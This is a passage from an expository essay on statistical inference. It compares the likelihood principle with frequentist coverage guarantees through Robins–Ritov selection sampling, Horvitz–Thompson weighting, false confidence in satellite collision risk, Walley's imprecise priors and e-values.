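The first product comes from the decisions about whom to test, and the second from the test results. Only the second contains unknowns, so the first is a constant factor. Suppose another agency used different selection probabilities but happened to test the same people and get the same results. The two likelihoods would be proportional, so the likelihood principle would require both agencies to draw the same conclusion about ψ. An analysis that obeys the principle must therefore ignore π.

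### Two towns that look the same

Ignoring the selection probabilities π can lead to badly wrong estimates. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) give a short proof in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, retold here with two towns. In both towns, the agency tests half of the types with probability 3/4 and the other half with probability 1/4. The rule that assigns these probabilities is so complicated that similar types often get different ones. In town A, 5/8 of each type would test positive. In town B, the proportion of each type that would test positive equals its selection probability, 3/4 or 1/4.

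| Outcome for a randomly drawn resident | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tested, positive | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Tested, negative | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| True ψ | 0.625 | 0.5 |

If no two sampled residents share a type, a method that ignores π gets data with the same distribution in both towns. ψ is 0.625 in one town and 0.5 in the other, so any estimate misses at least one of these values by at least 0.0625. In at least one town, the method therefore makes an error that large in at least half of all surveys.

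Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π is uniformly consistent. An estimator is uniformly consistent if some sample size guarantees a small error with high probability, whatever θ(x) and π(x) are. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that someone who obeys the likelihood principle must give the same answer whether or not they know π, and that nobody can guarantee a good answer without knowing it.

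The theorem describes a worst case. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains that the proof constructs a new, more irregular population for each sample size. In a town with a fixed number of types, a large enough survey would include many residents of each type, and the problem would disappear. But with a billion types, that survey would have to be larger than any real town.

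### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A frequentist who uses π has an easy solution, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed in 1952:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ/π(Xᵢ).

A positive result from somebody who had a 1/4 chance of being tested counts four times, to make up for similar people the agency did not test. For type x, R is 1 with probability π(x) and Y is 1 with probability θ(x), independently. The average of RY/π(x) is therefore π(x)θ(x)/π(x) = θ(x). Averaging over the town gives ψ, so the estimator is unbiased for every possible θ(x).

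It also comes with a guaranteed interval. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1/δ, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of such terms can stray, gives

P(|ψ̂ − ψ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²ε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives a half-width of

(1/δ) √(log(2/α)/(2n)).

With 10,000 residents, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.136. The interval ψ̂ ± 0.136 has at least 95% coverage for any infection rates and any number of types.

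The guaranteed half-width is conservative. In the two towns, δ is 1/4, so the half-width is 0.054, but the estimator's standard error is only about 0.01. Ten thousand residents are therefore more than enough to tell the towns apart.

*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* compares randomized trials with observational studies in medical research. In a randomized trial, researchers know each patient's probability of receiving the treatment, so they can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In an observational study, they do not know these probabilities and need further assumptions.

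The example is also awkward for frequentists who favor conditioning. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) describes the coin that decides whom to test as ancillary. But if we condition on the coin's results, we consider only repetitions in which the agency tests the same people, and the estimator's average over those repetitions is no longer ψ. A frequentist keeps the guarantee only by not conditioning on who was tested, whereas the remedy in Welch's example was to condition on an ancillary.

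### How Bayesians have replied

The simplest prior draws θ(x) for each type independently from a uniform distribution. It implies that ψ, an average of a billion independent draws, is almost certainly within 0.00002 of one half, even though the prior looks like ignorance. Test results for 5,000 types hardly change that. In town A, a Bayesian with this prior reports a 95% credible interval from 0.49998 to 0.50002 when the true value is 0.625. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, points out more generally that independent priors for thousands of similar parameters imply near certainty about their averages, and asks whether anybody is really committed to that.

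A Bayesian does not have to use such a prior. *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) objects that Larry Wasserman, in his textbook version of the argument, never clearly specified the prior he was criticizing. In a hierarchical model, the types' infection rates come from a common distribution with an unknown mean, so results for the tested types provide information about the others. Datta and Polson review several such solutions in *Inverse Probability Weighting* (2026). One, by Li, gives the estimate (positives + 1)/(tests + 2), which is nearly the proportion of positives among the people tested.

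Li's estimate works very well when θ(x) and π(x) are unrelated. Datta and Polson simulated surveys of 100 people from a population of 1,000 types, with selection probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The average squared error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator was three to eight times that of Li's. But when the two are related, Li's estimate converges to

ψ + Cov(θ(X), π(X))/E[π(X)].

The second term is the selection bias, which is the proportion of positives among the people tested minus the proportion in the whole town. In town B, it is (1/16)/(1/2) = 0.125, so Li's estimate converges to 0.625 instead of 0.5.

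Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint proposed a similar model with normal data and argued that θ(x) and π(x) are very unlikely to be related if they arise independently. Ritov and colleagues replied that two independent quantities can easily look related if each varies gradually. For example, the correlation between two independent random walks can fall almost anywhere between −1 and 1, however long the walks are. Infection rates and selection probabilities might both vary gradually across some network of neighbourhoods or workplaces that the analyst doesn't know about.

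The economist Christopher Sims suggested several other solutions. He proposed assuming that θ(x) is smooth, so that similar types have similar infection rates. Ritov and colleagues agree that if θ(x) is smooth enough, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies and the Bayesian estimate is better than Horvitz and Thompson's. Robins and Wasserman answer that with many characteristics, θ(x) has to be extremely smooth before one type's infection rate helps much in estimating another's, and that assuming that much smoothness can introduce a large bias. Sims also suggested grouping the types by selection probability and estimating an infection rate for each group. In town B, this gives rates of about 75% and 25%, which average to the correct 0.5.

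| Method | Typical estimate in town A (ψ = 0.625) | Typical estimate in town B (ψ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform priors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Li's hierarchical prior | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Separate rate for each selection probability | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The two methods that succeed in both towns use π. A Bayesian can also choose a prior that nearly reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Ritov and colleagues do this by centring the prior for each type's infection rate on a value whose log-odds are proportional to 1/π(x). Fitting the constant then gives each tested person a weight of 1/π(x). The same prior fails for other quantities, such as the infection rate among residents whose selection probability is above some value. Robins and Wasserman call such constructions "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone should bother with them when the frequentist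 estimator is available.

### Is it honest to use π in the prior?

Ritov and colleagues distinguish Bayesians whose priors express beliefs from pragmatic Bayesians, who use priors to generate good procedures. A pragmatic Bayesian can use the selection probabilities π freely. For Bayesians of the first kind, Ritov and colleagues give the example of a university that chooses students for a survey with probabilities based on everything it knows about them. A statistician who wants to know how many students are firstborn has no reason to change their opinion after learning these probabilities. Robins and Ritov argued more generally that once a Bayesian has asked the designer for all their opinions about θ(x), learning π should make no further difference.

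Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, gives a Bayesian reason to use the selection probability π. If the priors for θ(x) and π(x) are independent, the prior for the selection bias is concentrated near zero. In Linero's regression example, the standard deviation of this prior shrinks like 1/√P, where P is the number of measured characteristics. Measuring a hundred times as many characteristics therefore cuts it to a tenth, although the bias itself does not depend on how many characteristics the analyst measures. The data cannot correct this if P grows in proportion to the sample size. Linero recommends including the selection probability in the model of the outcome, which lets the analyst express real uncertainty about the bias.

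Linero's argument weakens the conflict with the likelihood principle in many practical cases. If the agency tests some types more often because it expects more infections there, its choice of π carries information about θ(x). Berger and Wolpert's conditions for applying the principle then fail, so the principle does not require the analyst to ignore π. The conflict remains when the analyst believes that the design is uninformative. That analyst can obey the principle and will be right on average over their prior, but has no protection against error in a town like B.

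### Basu's elephants

Using selection probabilities can also give absurd results. In Basu's (1971) circus example, a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, and they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4900. They pick Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 times Sambo's weight, barely more than the weight of one elephant. Had they picked Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

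The estimator is still unbiased. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the true total is 200 tonnes, and the estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. The estimate averages 200 tonnes, but it is always either too low by a factor of about 50 or too high by a factor of 98. It misleads in every repetition, so it violates even the weak repeated-sampling principle, and a frequentist need not use it. The guaranteed interval for the health survey would also be 490 times as wide if δ were 1/4900 instead of 0.1.

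Jaroslav Hájek suggested dividing by the sum of the weights 1/π instead of the sample size. With one elephant, 1/π cancels and the estimate is 50 times the elephant's weight, whichever elephant is chosen. If old records are available, Hájek's method can also multiply the herd's old total weight by the ratio of the chosen elephant's present weight to its old weight, which gives a sensible estimate even if Jumbo is chosen.

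The circus owner does well without selection probabilities because the old records show how the unweighed elephants compare with Sambo. The health agency has no such knowledge about the types it did not test. Obeying the likelihood principle does little harm to long-run reliability when a trustworthy model connects what we observed to what we did not, but it can do a great deal of harm when the selection probabilities are the only reliable connection.

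### False confidence

A posterior distribution can also mislead when there are very few parameters. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) prove in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that any posterior with a bounded density over a continuous parameter gives high probability to some false statements in most repetitions. For any true value θ, there is a set A that does not contain θ but receives posterior probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of repetitions. The same holds for any other percentages below 100%.

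In the proof, A is everything except a tiny region around θ. Suppose a measurement X has a N(θ, 1) distribution and the prior is flat. The posterior density never exceeds 0.399, so an interval of width 0.125 has posterior probability of at most 0.05. If θ is 3, the statement "θ is not between 2.94 and 3.06" is false, yet its posterior probability is at least 95% whatever the measurement is. More data does not remove the problem, because we can choose a narrower interval.

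This looks like a trick, since nobody would ask about that interval without already knowing θ. Balch and colleagues accept that whether the affected statements matter in practice must be judged case by case, but they think "these two satellites will not collide" is one that does.

Tracking data give an estimated distance between two satellites at their closest approach, with an uncertainty of standard deviation S in each direction. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than R, their combined radius. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of a collision in the standard calculation is only

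1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

If S is ten times R, the calculated probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Worse data make S larger and can lower the probability further, which engineers call probability dilution. Balch and colleagues report that S is usually hundreds of metres, so a ratio of S to R above 10 is normal.

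Operators know that these probabilities are small, and a NASA group treats anything above 0.044% as high risk. The next table shows how well this threshold works for two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres that are heading for a direct hit.

| Uncertainty S | Highest possible collision probability | Chance that the threshold detects the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.50% | 91.2% |
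| 100 m | 0.12% | 64.8% |
| Above about 170 m | Below 0.044% | 0% |

If the true positions in a long series of close approaches are spread evenly over a wide area, only about 0.5% of the cases where tracking with S = 50 m predicts a direct hit will end in a collision. The Bayesian probability is then an accurate frequency. Balch and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about giving probabilities to fixed unknowns, although they acknowledge that a posterior can be interpreted as a frequency when its prior describes real frequencies. The operator's mistake would be to compare this probability with a fixed threshold without considering how many collisions the threshold misses.

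The theorem also covers frequentist confidence distributions, which spread confidence over the values of θ as if it were probability, so it isn't specific to the likelihood principle. Somebody who obeys the likelihood principle but reports only likelihood ratios avoids the problem, because they never assign a probability to "no collision". Balch and colleagues recommend a manoeuvre whenever the uncertainty regions around the two satellites' predicted positions overlap. This limits the rate of missed collisions but requires more manoeuvres when tracking is poor.

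### Credible sets with very many parameters

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, and coverage can collapse without that assumption. Suppose we measure each of k parameters β₁, …, βₖ once, with N(0, 1) errors, and give each an independent N(0, 1) prior. As in the earlier example with one measurement, the posterior for βᵢ has mean Xᵢ/2 and variance 1/2. A 95% credible set for all the parameters together is a ball around the posterior means that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

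Under the posterior, the squared distance from the centre of the ball to the true parameters is about k/2. Over repeated measurements, it averages about k(1 + b)/4, where b is the average of the true βᵢ². These agree if b is 1, its expected value under the prior. If b is 1.5, the distance is typically larger than the posterior implies, and random variation in the distance shrinks relative to this gap as k grows.

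| Number of parameters | Coverage if b = 1 | Coverage if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% | Less than 0.01% |

Estimating the prior's variance from the data can fix this, because a thousand measurements clearly show that b is 1.5. But this fix does not work for every question about the parameters. Ritov and colleagues took a picture of a jet of fluid with 110,100 pixels, added random noise, and estimated the original using a normal prior with the correct variance. This reduced the average squared error per pixel from 169 to about 110. (They report a 65% reduction, but 110 is 65% of 169.) They then estimated a weighted sum of the pixels, using an unrelated picture of a spine as the weights. The typical error in this sum was 1.04 using the noisy picture and 19.01 using the Bayesian estimate.

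The Bayesian method moves every pixel towards the average, which makes many small errors. The prior implies that these errors will cancel in a weighted sum, but the two pictures happened to be correlated, so the errors added up. The posterior standard deviation of the sum is about 0.84, so a 95% credible interval would extend only 1.6 on each side of an estimate that was wrong by 19.

The stopping rule can cause the same problem. In another simulation, Ritov and colleagues used the spine picture to set the number of observations for each pixel of the jet. The typical error in the estimated sum of the pixels was 0.05 for the Bayesian method and 0.009 for maximum likelihood. When every pixel had the same number of observations, the two errors were almost equal.

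A flat prior avoids shrinking the estimates but can still be unreliable in repeated sampling. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Charles Stein's example as a test case. The aim is to estimate the squared length of a vector of k parameters, the sum of the βᵢ², from observations Xᵢ with N(0, 1) errors. With flat priors, the 95% credible interval for each βᵢ has exactly 95% coverage. But the posterior mean of the sum of the βᵢ² is too high by 2k on average, because the measurement errors add k and the posterior's spread adds another k. With 100 parameters and a true sum of 100, the posterior is typically centred on 300 with a standard deviation of about 32. The simple frequentist estimate, the sum of (Xᵢ² − 1), is unbiased and has a standard error of 24.

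Ritov and colleagues also prove a result in the Bayesian's favour. If a uniformly accurate frequentist estimator exists, the posterior is equally accurate for every parameter value in some set that has prior probability 1. In high dimensions, however, the values outside this set can be quite ordinary. For example, a prior may make the parameters normal with a common unknown variance. A normal distribution's fourth moment is 3 times the square of its variance. Under this prior, the probability that the parameters' fourth moment is less than 2.5 times the square of their variance is 0.82 for 5 parameters, 0.27 for 50 and 0.0025 for 500. With 500 parameters, a researcher who chose the normal distribution for convenience has almost ruled out such values without meaning to.

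In 1993, Dennis Cox (not the David Cox of the repeated-sampling principles) studied credible regions for unknown curves, which have infinitely many parameters. He proved that under a common kind of prior for smooth curves, these regions usually cover the truth more often than their stated probability. But even for curves drawn from the prior itself, the coverage falls below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. David Freedman showed in 1999 that the Bernstein–von Mises agreement fails even in the simplest models of this kind.

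Later work has found conditions under which coverage is good. In 2011 Bartek Knapik, Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten showed that credible sets for a curve cover it reliably if typical curves under the prior are rougher than the true one. If they are smoother, coverage can fall to zero. Botond Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten extended this in 2015 to priors whose smoothness is chosen using the data. Their credible sets, enlarged by a constant factor, have good coverage except for certain curves whose coarse features are a misleading guide to their fine detail. Ismaël Castillo and Richard Nickl proved versions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for curves using a measure of distance that gives less weight to fine detail.

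## Can one method satisfy both principles?

Birnbaum concluded in 1969 that no concept of evidence could meet even minimal versions of both principles. In his main example, which Cox and Hinkley retold in their textbook, θ can be any whole number from 0 to 100. If θ is 0, the outcome is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100; otherwise, the outcome always equals θ.

Suppose the outcome is 37. This outcome is certain if θ is 37 and has probability 1/100 if θ is 0, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 for θ = 37 over θ = 0. Every other outcome gives the same ratio against θ = 0, even when θ is 0. The rule that keeps each θ whose likelihood exceeds 0.15 times the maximum had good coverage for the coin, but here it would exclude 0 every time.

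Walley attributes the problem in the example to one way of using the likelihood, not to the likelihood principle. The ratio of 100 compares θ = 0 with whichever value best fits the outcome, so the rival hypothesis changes with the outcome. Someone who chose 37 as the rival in advance would get a ratio of 100 in only 1% of repetitions when θ is 0.

If we have no particular rival in mind, we can average the likelihood over a prior. With a uniform prior on 1 to 100, the average is 1/100 whatever the outcome. The likelihood of θ = 0 is also 1/100, so the Bayes factor is 1. A Bayesian who spreads the prior evenly over all 101 values gives θ = 0 a probability of 1/101 both before and after seeing the outcome. These calculations obey the likelihood principle and don't mislead anyone when θ is 0.

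### Comparing each θ with the average likelihood

The same idea gives a confidence set for any model. Choose a prior with a total probability of 1 that does not depend on the study's plan, and calculate the marginal likelihood m(x). Then keep every θ that satisfies

L(θ) > α m(x).

With α = 0.05, the set leaves out a value of θ only if its likelihood is at most a twentieth of the average, m(x). In the 0-to-100 example with the uniform prior on all 101 values, m(x) is 0.01, so after an outcome of 37 the set contains 0 and 37.

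This set obeys the likelihood principle, because multiplying the likelihood by a constant multiplies both sides by that constant. To find its coverage, hold θ fixed at its true value and consider the ratio m(X)/f(X | θ) over repetitions. Its average is

Σ f(x | θ) × m(x)/f(x | θ) = Σ m(x) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers the outcomes that are possible at θ. The set leaves out the true θ only when this ratio is at least 1/α. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 can be that large in at most a fraction α of repetitions, since otherwise those repetitions alone would push the average above 1. The coverage is therefore at least 1 − α at every θ.

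The proof works for any plan that could have produced the data, so the guarantee holds under every noninformative stopping rule. Ville's inequality gives a stronger result. If the researcher recalculates the set after every observation, the probability that it ever leaves out the true θ is at most α. Statisticians call such a series of sets a confidence sequence. Herbert Robbins pioneered constructing confidence sequences by averaging over a prior, according to *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026).

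For 9 heads and 3 tails with a uniform prior, the 95% set is 0.34 to 0.97 whether the plan was to flip twelve times or to stop at the third tail. The usual confidence interval is 0.43 to 0.95 under the first plan and 0.48 to 0.95 under the second.

### What the guarantee costs

The set is wider because it has to allow for every plan. Suppose n measurements have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the prior for the mean is N(0, 1), and the sample mean is 0. Walley's formula then gives a half-width of

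√(log(n + 1) − 2 log α) / √n.

| Measurements | Half-width of the usual 95% interval | Half-width from L(θ) > 0.05 m(x) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.59 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.326 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0390 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.00445 | 2.3 |

A researcher would need about 305 measurements instead of 100 to get an interval with a half-width of 0.196. If the researcher always takes exactly 100 measurements, the extra width is unnecessary, because the coverage at a mean of 0 is 99.9%.

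The prior affects the width of the set, and a badly chosen one makes it wider, but with any prior the set misses the true mean at most 5% of the time, wherever the mean is. After a single measurement of 3, the credible interval from the N(0, 1) prior ended at 2.89, below the measurement. The set based on the same prior runs from −0.34 to 6.34.

A better method could reduce the extra interval width needed to satisfy both principles, but not eliminate it. A method that obeys the likelihood principle gives the same interval whatever the stopping rule, so its coverage must hold even when an experimenter samples until the interval excludes a chosen value. If the interval's width is a fixed number of standard errors, this will eventually happen even when that value is true. The number of standard errors must therefore grow with the sample size, though it can grow very slowly.

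### Walley's neighbourhood of priors

Walley reached a similar result in 2002 from a Bayesian direction. Instead of one prior, he uses a large set of them, called a contamination neighbourhood. It contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)Q + εP,

where Q is a fixed prior and P can be any distribution at all. The contamination weight ε is the share of the prior probability that we can put anywhere. We apply Bayes' theorem to every prior in the neighbourhood and report the highest posterior probability that any of them gives to a hypothesis. This is the hypothesis's upper probability, and a low value counts as evidence against it.

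To find the upper probability of a single value θ, we put all of the free probability ε on θ. If Q is continuous, the result is

κL(θ) / (m(x) + κL(θ)), with κ = ε/(1 − ε),

where m(x) is the marginal likelihood under Q. It depends on the data only through the likelihood function, and multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change it.

Walley's theorem is that these upper probabilities also meet his frequentist requirement, that the true θ should get a score of δ or less in at most a fraction δ of repetitions, if ε is at least 1/(2 − δ₀). Here δ₀ is the highest score at which the requirement must hold. The main step is to rearrange the formula. The upper probability is at most δ exactly when

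L(θ) ≤ (1/κ) × δ/(1 − δ) × m(x).

By the Markov argument above, this happens at the true θ in at most a fraction (1/κ) × δ/(1 − δ) of repetitions. When ε = 1/(2 − δ₀), 1/κ is 1 − δ₀, so this bound is (1 − δ₀)δ/(1 − δ), which is at most δ whenever δ is at most δ₀.

With δ₀ = 0.1, the weight must be at least 10/19. The neighbourhood is then so large that, before any data are observed, every value of θ has an upper probability above one half. Walley shows that when θ is continuous, no smaller weight works for all sampling models. When θ has only two possible values and Q is uniform, a weight of 1/19 is enough.

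The theorem also settles the problem of choosing an ancillary statistic. Conditioning on an ancillary statistic multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so it does not change the scores, and the guarantee also holds for the conditional model. In Evans's two-by-two table, for example, a frequentist could condition on either the row or the column and get the same score with the same guarantee.

In Welch's example of two measurements from a uniform distribution, the likelihood is the same for every value of θ consistent with the data. The rule L(θ) > α m(x) therefore keeps all of these values at any confidence level, so the rescuers looking for the submarine's hatch would learn only which positions the bubbles had ruled out.

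### How much power is lost?

The scores are often too high to be useful because they have to be valid under every plan. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the upper probability that θ is at most one half is 0.46 if Q is uniform and ε is 10/19. Another of Walley's scores, the highest likelihood under the hypothesis divided by m(x), is 0.70. By comparison, the p-values were 0.073 and 0.033, and the posterior probability under the uniform prior was 0.046.

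More data against a hypothesis would eventually give it a low upper probability, but its p-value would become low sooner. Walley's example tests the hypothesis that at least half the marbles in a bag are red by drawing marbles with replacement. If one of ten draws is red, the p-value is 0.011 when ten draws were planned, and Walley's upper probability is 0.112. The upper probability falls to 0.042 if one of twelve draws is red.

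Caution can be an advantage. Walley discusses a clinical trial whose adaptive rule favoured whichever treatment was doing better. Eleven patients received the new treatment and all recovered, while the only patient who received the control did not. Statisticians proposed p-values from 0.00049 to 0.62, depending on the test statistic and on what they conditioned on. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that the control is at least as good as the new treatment is 0.011, which Walley considers unreasonably low given that only one patient received the control. His upper probability for the same hypothesis is 0.466.

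Walley prefers to recover some power by weakening the frequentist requirement. For a coin, he recommends a smaller set of priors, all the Beta(t, 1 − t) distributions with t between 0 and 1, which he calls the imprecise beta model. For 9 heads and 3 tails, its equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.95. This is the same as the usual interval for the twelve-flip plan because the extremes of the set are the priors 1/θ and 1/(1 − θ), which reproduced the two ends of that interval.

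This model gives the same interval under the three-tail plan, where its coverage is still at least 95%. Walley proves that this coverage guarantee holds for every monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever it would end the study at some count of heads and tails, it would also end it at any higher counts. The twelve-flip and three-tail plans are monotone, but a plan to stop when heads outnumber tails by ten is not, because more tails could cancel the lead. The imprecise beta model therefore obeys the likelihood principle with almost no loss, but it doesn't protect against an experimenter who waits for an impressive result.

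### E-values

The ratio m(x)/L(θ) is an example of an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Chugg and colleagues describe an e-value as the payoff of a bet that costs one dollar. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet has no expected profit, so a payoff of $20 is evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, a payoff of $20 or more occurs in at most 5% of repetitions when the null is true.

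Statisticians use e-processes for data that arrive over time. An e-process is a sequence of statistics that gives a valid e-value no matter when the researcher decides to stop. Computing a separate e-value for each sample size does not guarantee this, because the researcher could stop when the e-value happened to be large.

Researchers can also multiply e-values from successive studies. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. The standard ways of combining p-values assume that the second study would have taken place whatever the first one showed, so they don't apply. Cancelling the extra patients doesn't make the original p-value valid either, if the boss would have paid for them after some other result. If the batches of patients are independent, the researchers can multiply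 the e-values, or report the first one if there is no second batch.

This flexibility makes e-values more demanding than p-values. Researchers can convert a p-value into an e-value, for example with the formula 1/(2√p), but a p-value of 0.05 then becomes an e-value of only 2.2, far below the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level.

### Which e-values obey the likelihood principle?

Many e-values violate the likelihood principle. Any test can be turned into an e-value that equals 0 if the test does not reject and 1 divided by the Type I error rate if it does. Under the twelve-flip plan, a 5% test rejects a fair coin after ten or more heads, which has probability 0.0193. Nine heads is too few to reject, so the e-value is 0. Under the three-tail plan, the test rejects after nine or more heads, which has probability 0.0327, so the e-value is 30.6. The same flips therefore count as no evidence or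 strong evidence against a fair coin, depending on the plan.

Chugg and colleagues distinguish two versions of the likelihood principle. The strict version, which is the usual one, requires equal evidence whenever the likelihoods are proportional. The loose version requires only that the evidence never exceed some likelihood ratio with a null distribution in the denominator. Every e-value E meets the loose version. For a null distribution with probabilities p(x), we can define q(x) as p(x)E(x) divided by the average of E under p. That average is at most 1, so E(x) is at most the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x).

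The loose version does not resolve the disagreement about the coin. For the three-tail test, q is the distribution of a fair coin's results among only those studies that reach nine heads, and it depends on the plan. An e-value can therefore be a likelihood ratio and still change when the plan changes.

An e-value does obey the strict version if it is the likelihood averaged over a fixed prior for the alternative, divided by the highest likelihood the null hypothesis allows. Chugg and colleagues discuss this as a form of universal inference, a method Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose the null hypothesis is θ ≤ 0.5 and the prior for the alternative is uniform from 0.5 to 1. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the average likelihood is 0.000667 and the highest under the null is 0.000244, so the e-value is 2.7.

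The Bayes factor for the same comparison was 21 because it averaged the likelihood over the null instead of taking the maximum. If a fair coin is flipped enough times, that Bayes factor is certain to reach 20, but the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it. Taking the maximum over the null is safe because it can only weaken the evidence against the null. In the 0-to-100 example, the maximum was over the alternatives, which exaggerated the evidence against the null.

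Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, separate the evidence from the cutoff for acting on it. A Bayesian who considers the two hypotheses equally probable and both errors equally serious rejects the null when the Bayes factor against it exceeds 1. If the null is a single distribution, a frequentist can use the same ratio as an e-value, but rejects at the 5% level only if it reaches 20.

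The next table is based mainly on Chugg and colleagues' comparison of these measures.

| Measure of evidence | Obeys the strict likelihood principle? | Limits false alarms with a fixed plan? | Limits false alarms under any stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | No | Yes | No |
| Likelihood ratio of two fixed hypotheses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio with the best-fitting alternative | Yes | Only with a cutoff chosen for the plan | No |
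| Bayes factor, priors independent of the plan | Yes | If the null is a single distribution | If the null is a single distribution |
| Bayes factor, priors chosen by a formal rule | Not in general | In some problems, such as the t-test | In some problems, such as the t-test |
| E-value | Some do | Yes | Only if it comes from an e-process |

Chugg and colleagues hesitate to say that any e-process for a composite null fully obeys the strict version, because designs can differ in more than their stopping rules. In an example from John Pratt, an engineer's voltage readings are all below 10. A statistician then learns that the voltmeter could not show anything above 10, and has to recalculate the p-value. The engineer says she would have used a second meter for higher readings, so the original p-value is correct after all. The next day she finds that the second meter was broken, so the p-value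 has to change again. The likelihood function for the observed readings is the same throughout. Chugg and colleagues consider it an open question whether e-processes can be defined so generally that details like these never matter.

### Using up the error rate

E-values usually have lower power than a test designed for a fixed plan because they let researchers continue collecting data. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show this in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* by comparing e-values with adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers can change the design partway through. After the first stage, a formula chosen in advance gives the Type I error rate that researchers may use in the second.

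Suppose the trial's overall rate is 5% and the first-stage results allow a second-stage test at the 20% level. This is equivalent to a first e-value of 0.20/0.05 = 4. If the second test rejects, it contributes an e-value of 1/0.20 = 5, and the product is exactly 20. Otherwise, the product is 0.

A design whose e-value always ends at 0 or 20 uses the full 5% error rate, but later studies cannot change a 0, because 0 times another e-value is still 0. Most e-values can end anywhere in between. A researcher who finishes with 8 has not rejected the null, but can collect more data and try to reach 20. Brannath and Fischer conclude that a test cannot fully have both advantages, the full use of the error rate and the option to continue after failing to reject.

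The freedom to stop early can more than make up for the lower power at a fixed sample size. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) studied surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as those of two political candidates, with randomly varied features. Researchers usually fix the sample size before they know how large the effects are. With confidence sequences, the probability of stopping before reaching the sample size that a fixed design would have needed was frequently above 50%, and the average saving was often more than 25% of the sample. These methods rely on large-sample approximations for regression coefficients rather than a full likelihood function, so the results show the value of flexible stopping but not of the likelihood principle itself.

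### The typicality principle

Jiang and colleagues start instead from the typicality principle, under which we should reject any value of θ for which the data would be sufficiently atypical. They describe this as "unapologetically orthogonal to the likelihood principle". For example, if we assume that measurements are normal with standard deviation 1, a hundred measurements that are all exactly 0 give the same likelihood function for the mean as a hundred scattered measurements that average 0, but only the scattered ones look like a typical sample.

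*A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (Martin, 2023) describes the simplest measure of typicality, which still uses the likelihood. It is based on the relative likelihood, which is the likelihood of θ divided by the maximum likelihood. The typicality of θ is the probability, if θ is true, of getting a relative likelihood at least as low as the observed one. In the 0-to-100 example, the relative likelihood of θ = 0 is 0.01 for every outcome, so the typicality of θ = 0 is 1. We should therefore expect a relative likelihood of 0.01 if θ is 0, even though a value that low looks like strong evidence against θ = 0.

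Martin applies the measure to a similar example of Basu's. An urn contains 1,000 balls, of which 20 carry the number θ and the other 980 carry distinct known multiples of θ, all between 9.9 and 10.1 times θ. We draw one ball. The value of θ with the highest likelihood is the number on the ball. Its likelihood is 20 times that of any alternative, but it is wrong 98% of the time. The typicality is 1 for this value and 0.98 for each of the 980 alternatives, so the measure does not rule any of them out.

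The typicality of a hypothesis that covers several values of θ is the highest typicality among those values. Martin uses this rule to avoid the false confidence that probability distributions can create. Suppose a measurement of θ with standard deviation 1 is 7. With a flat prior, the probability that θ is between 7.7 and 20 is about three times the probability that it is between 7.7 and 8, even though the extra values fit the data worse. The typicality is 0.48 for both ranges, because both include 7.7. The values of θ with typicality above 0.05 form a 95% confidence set.

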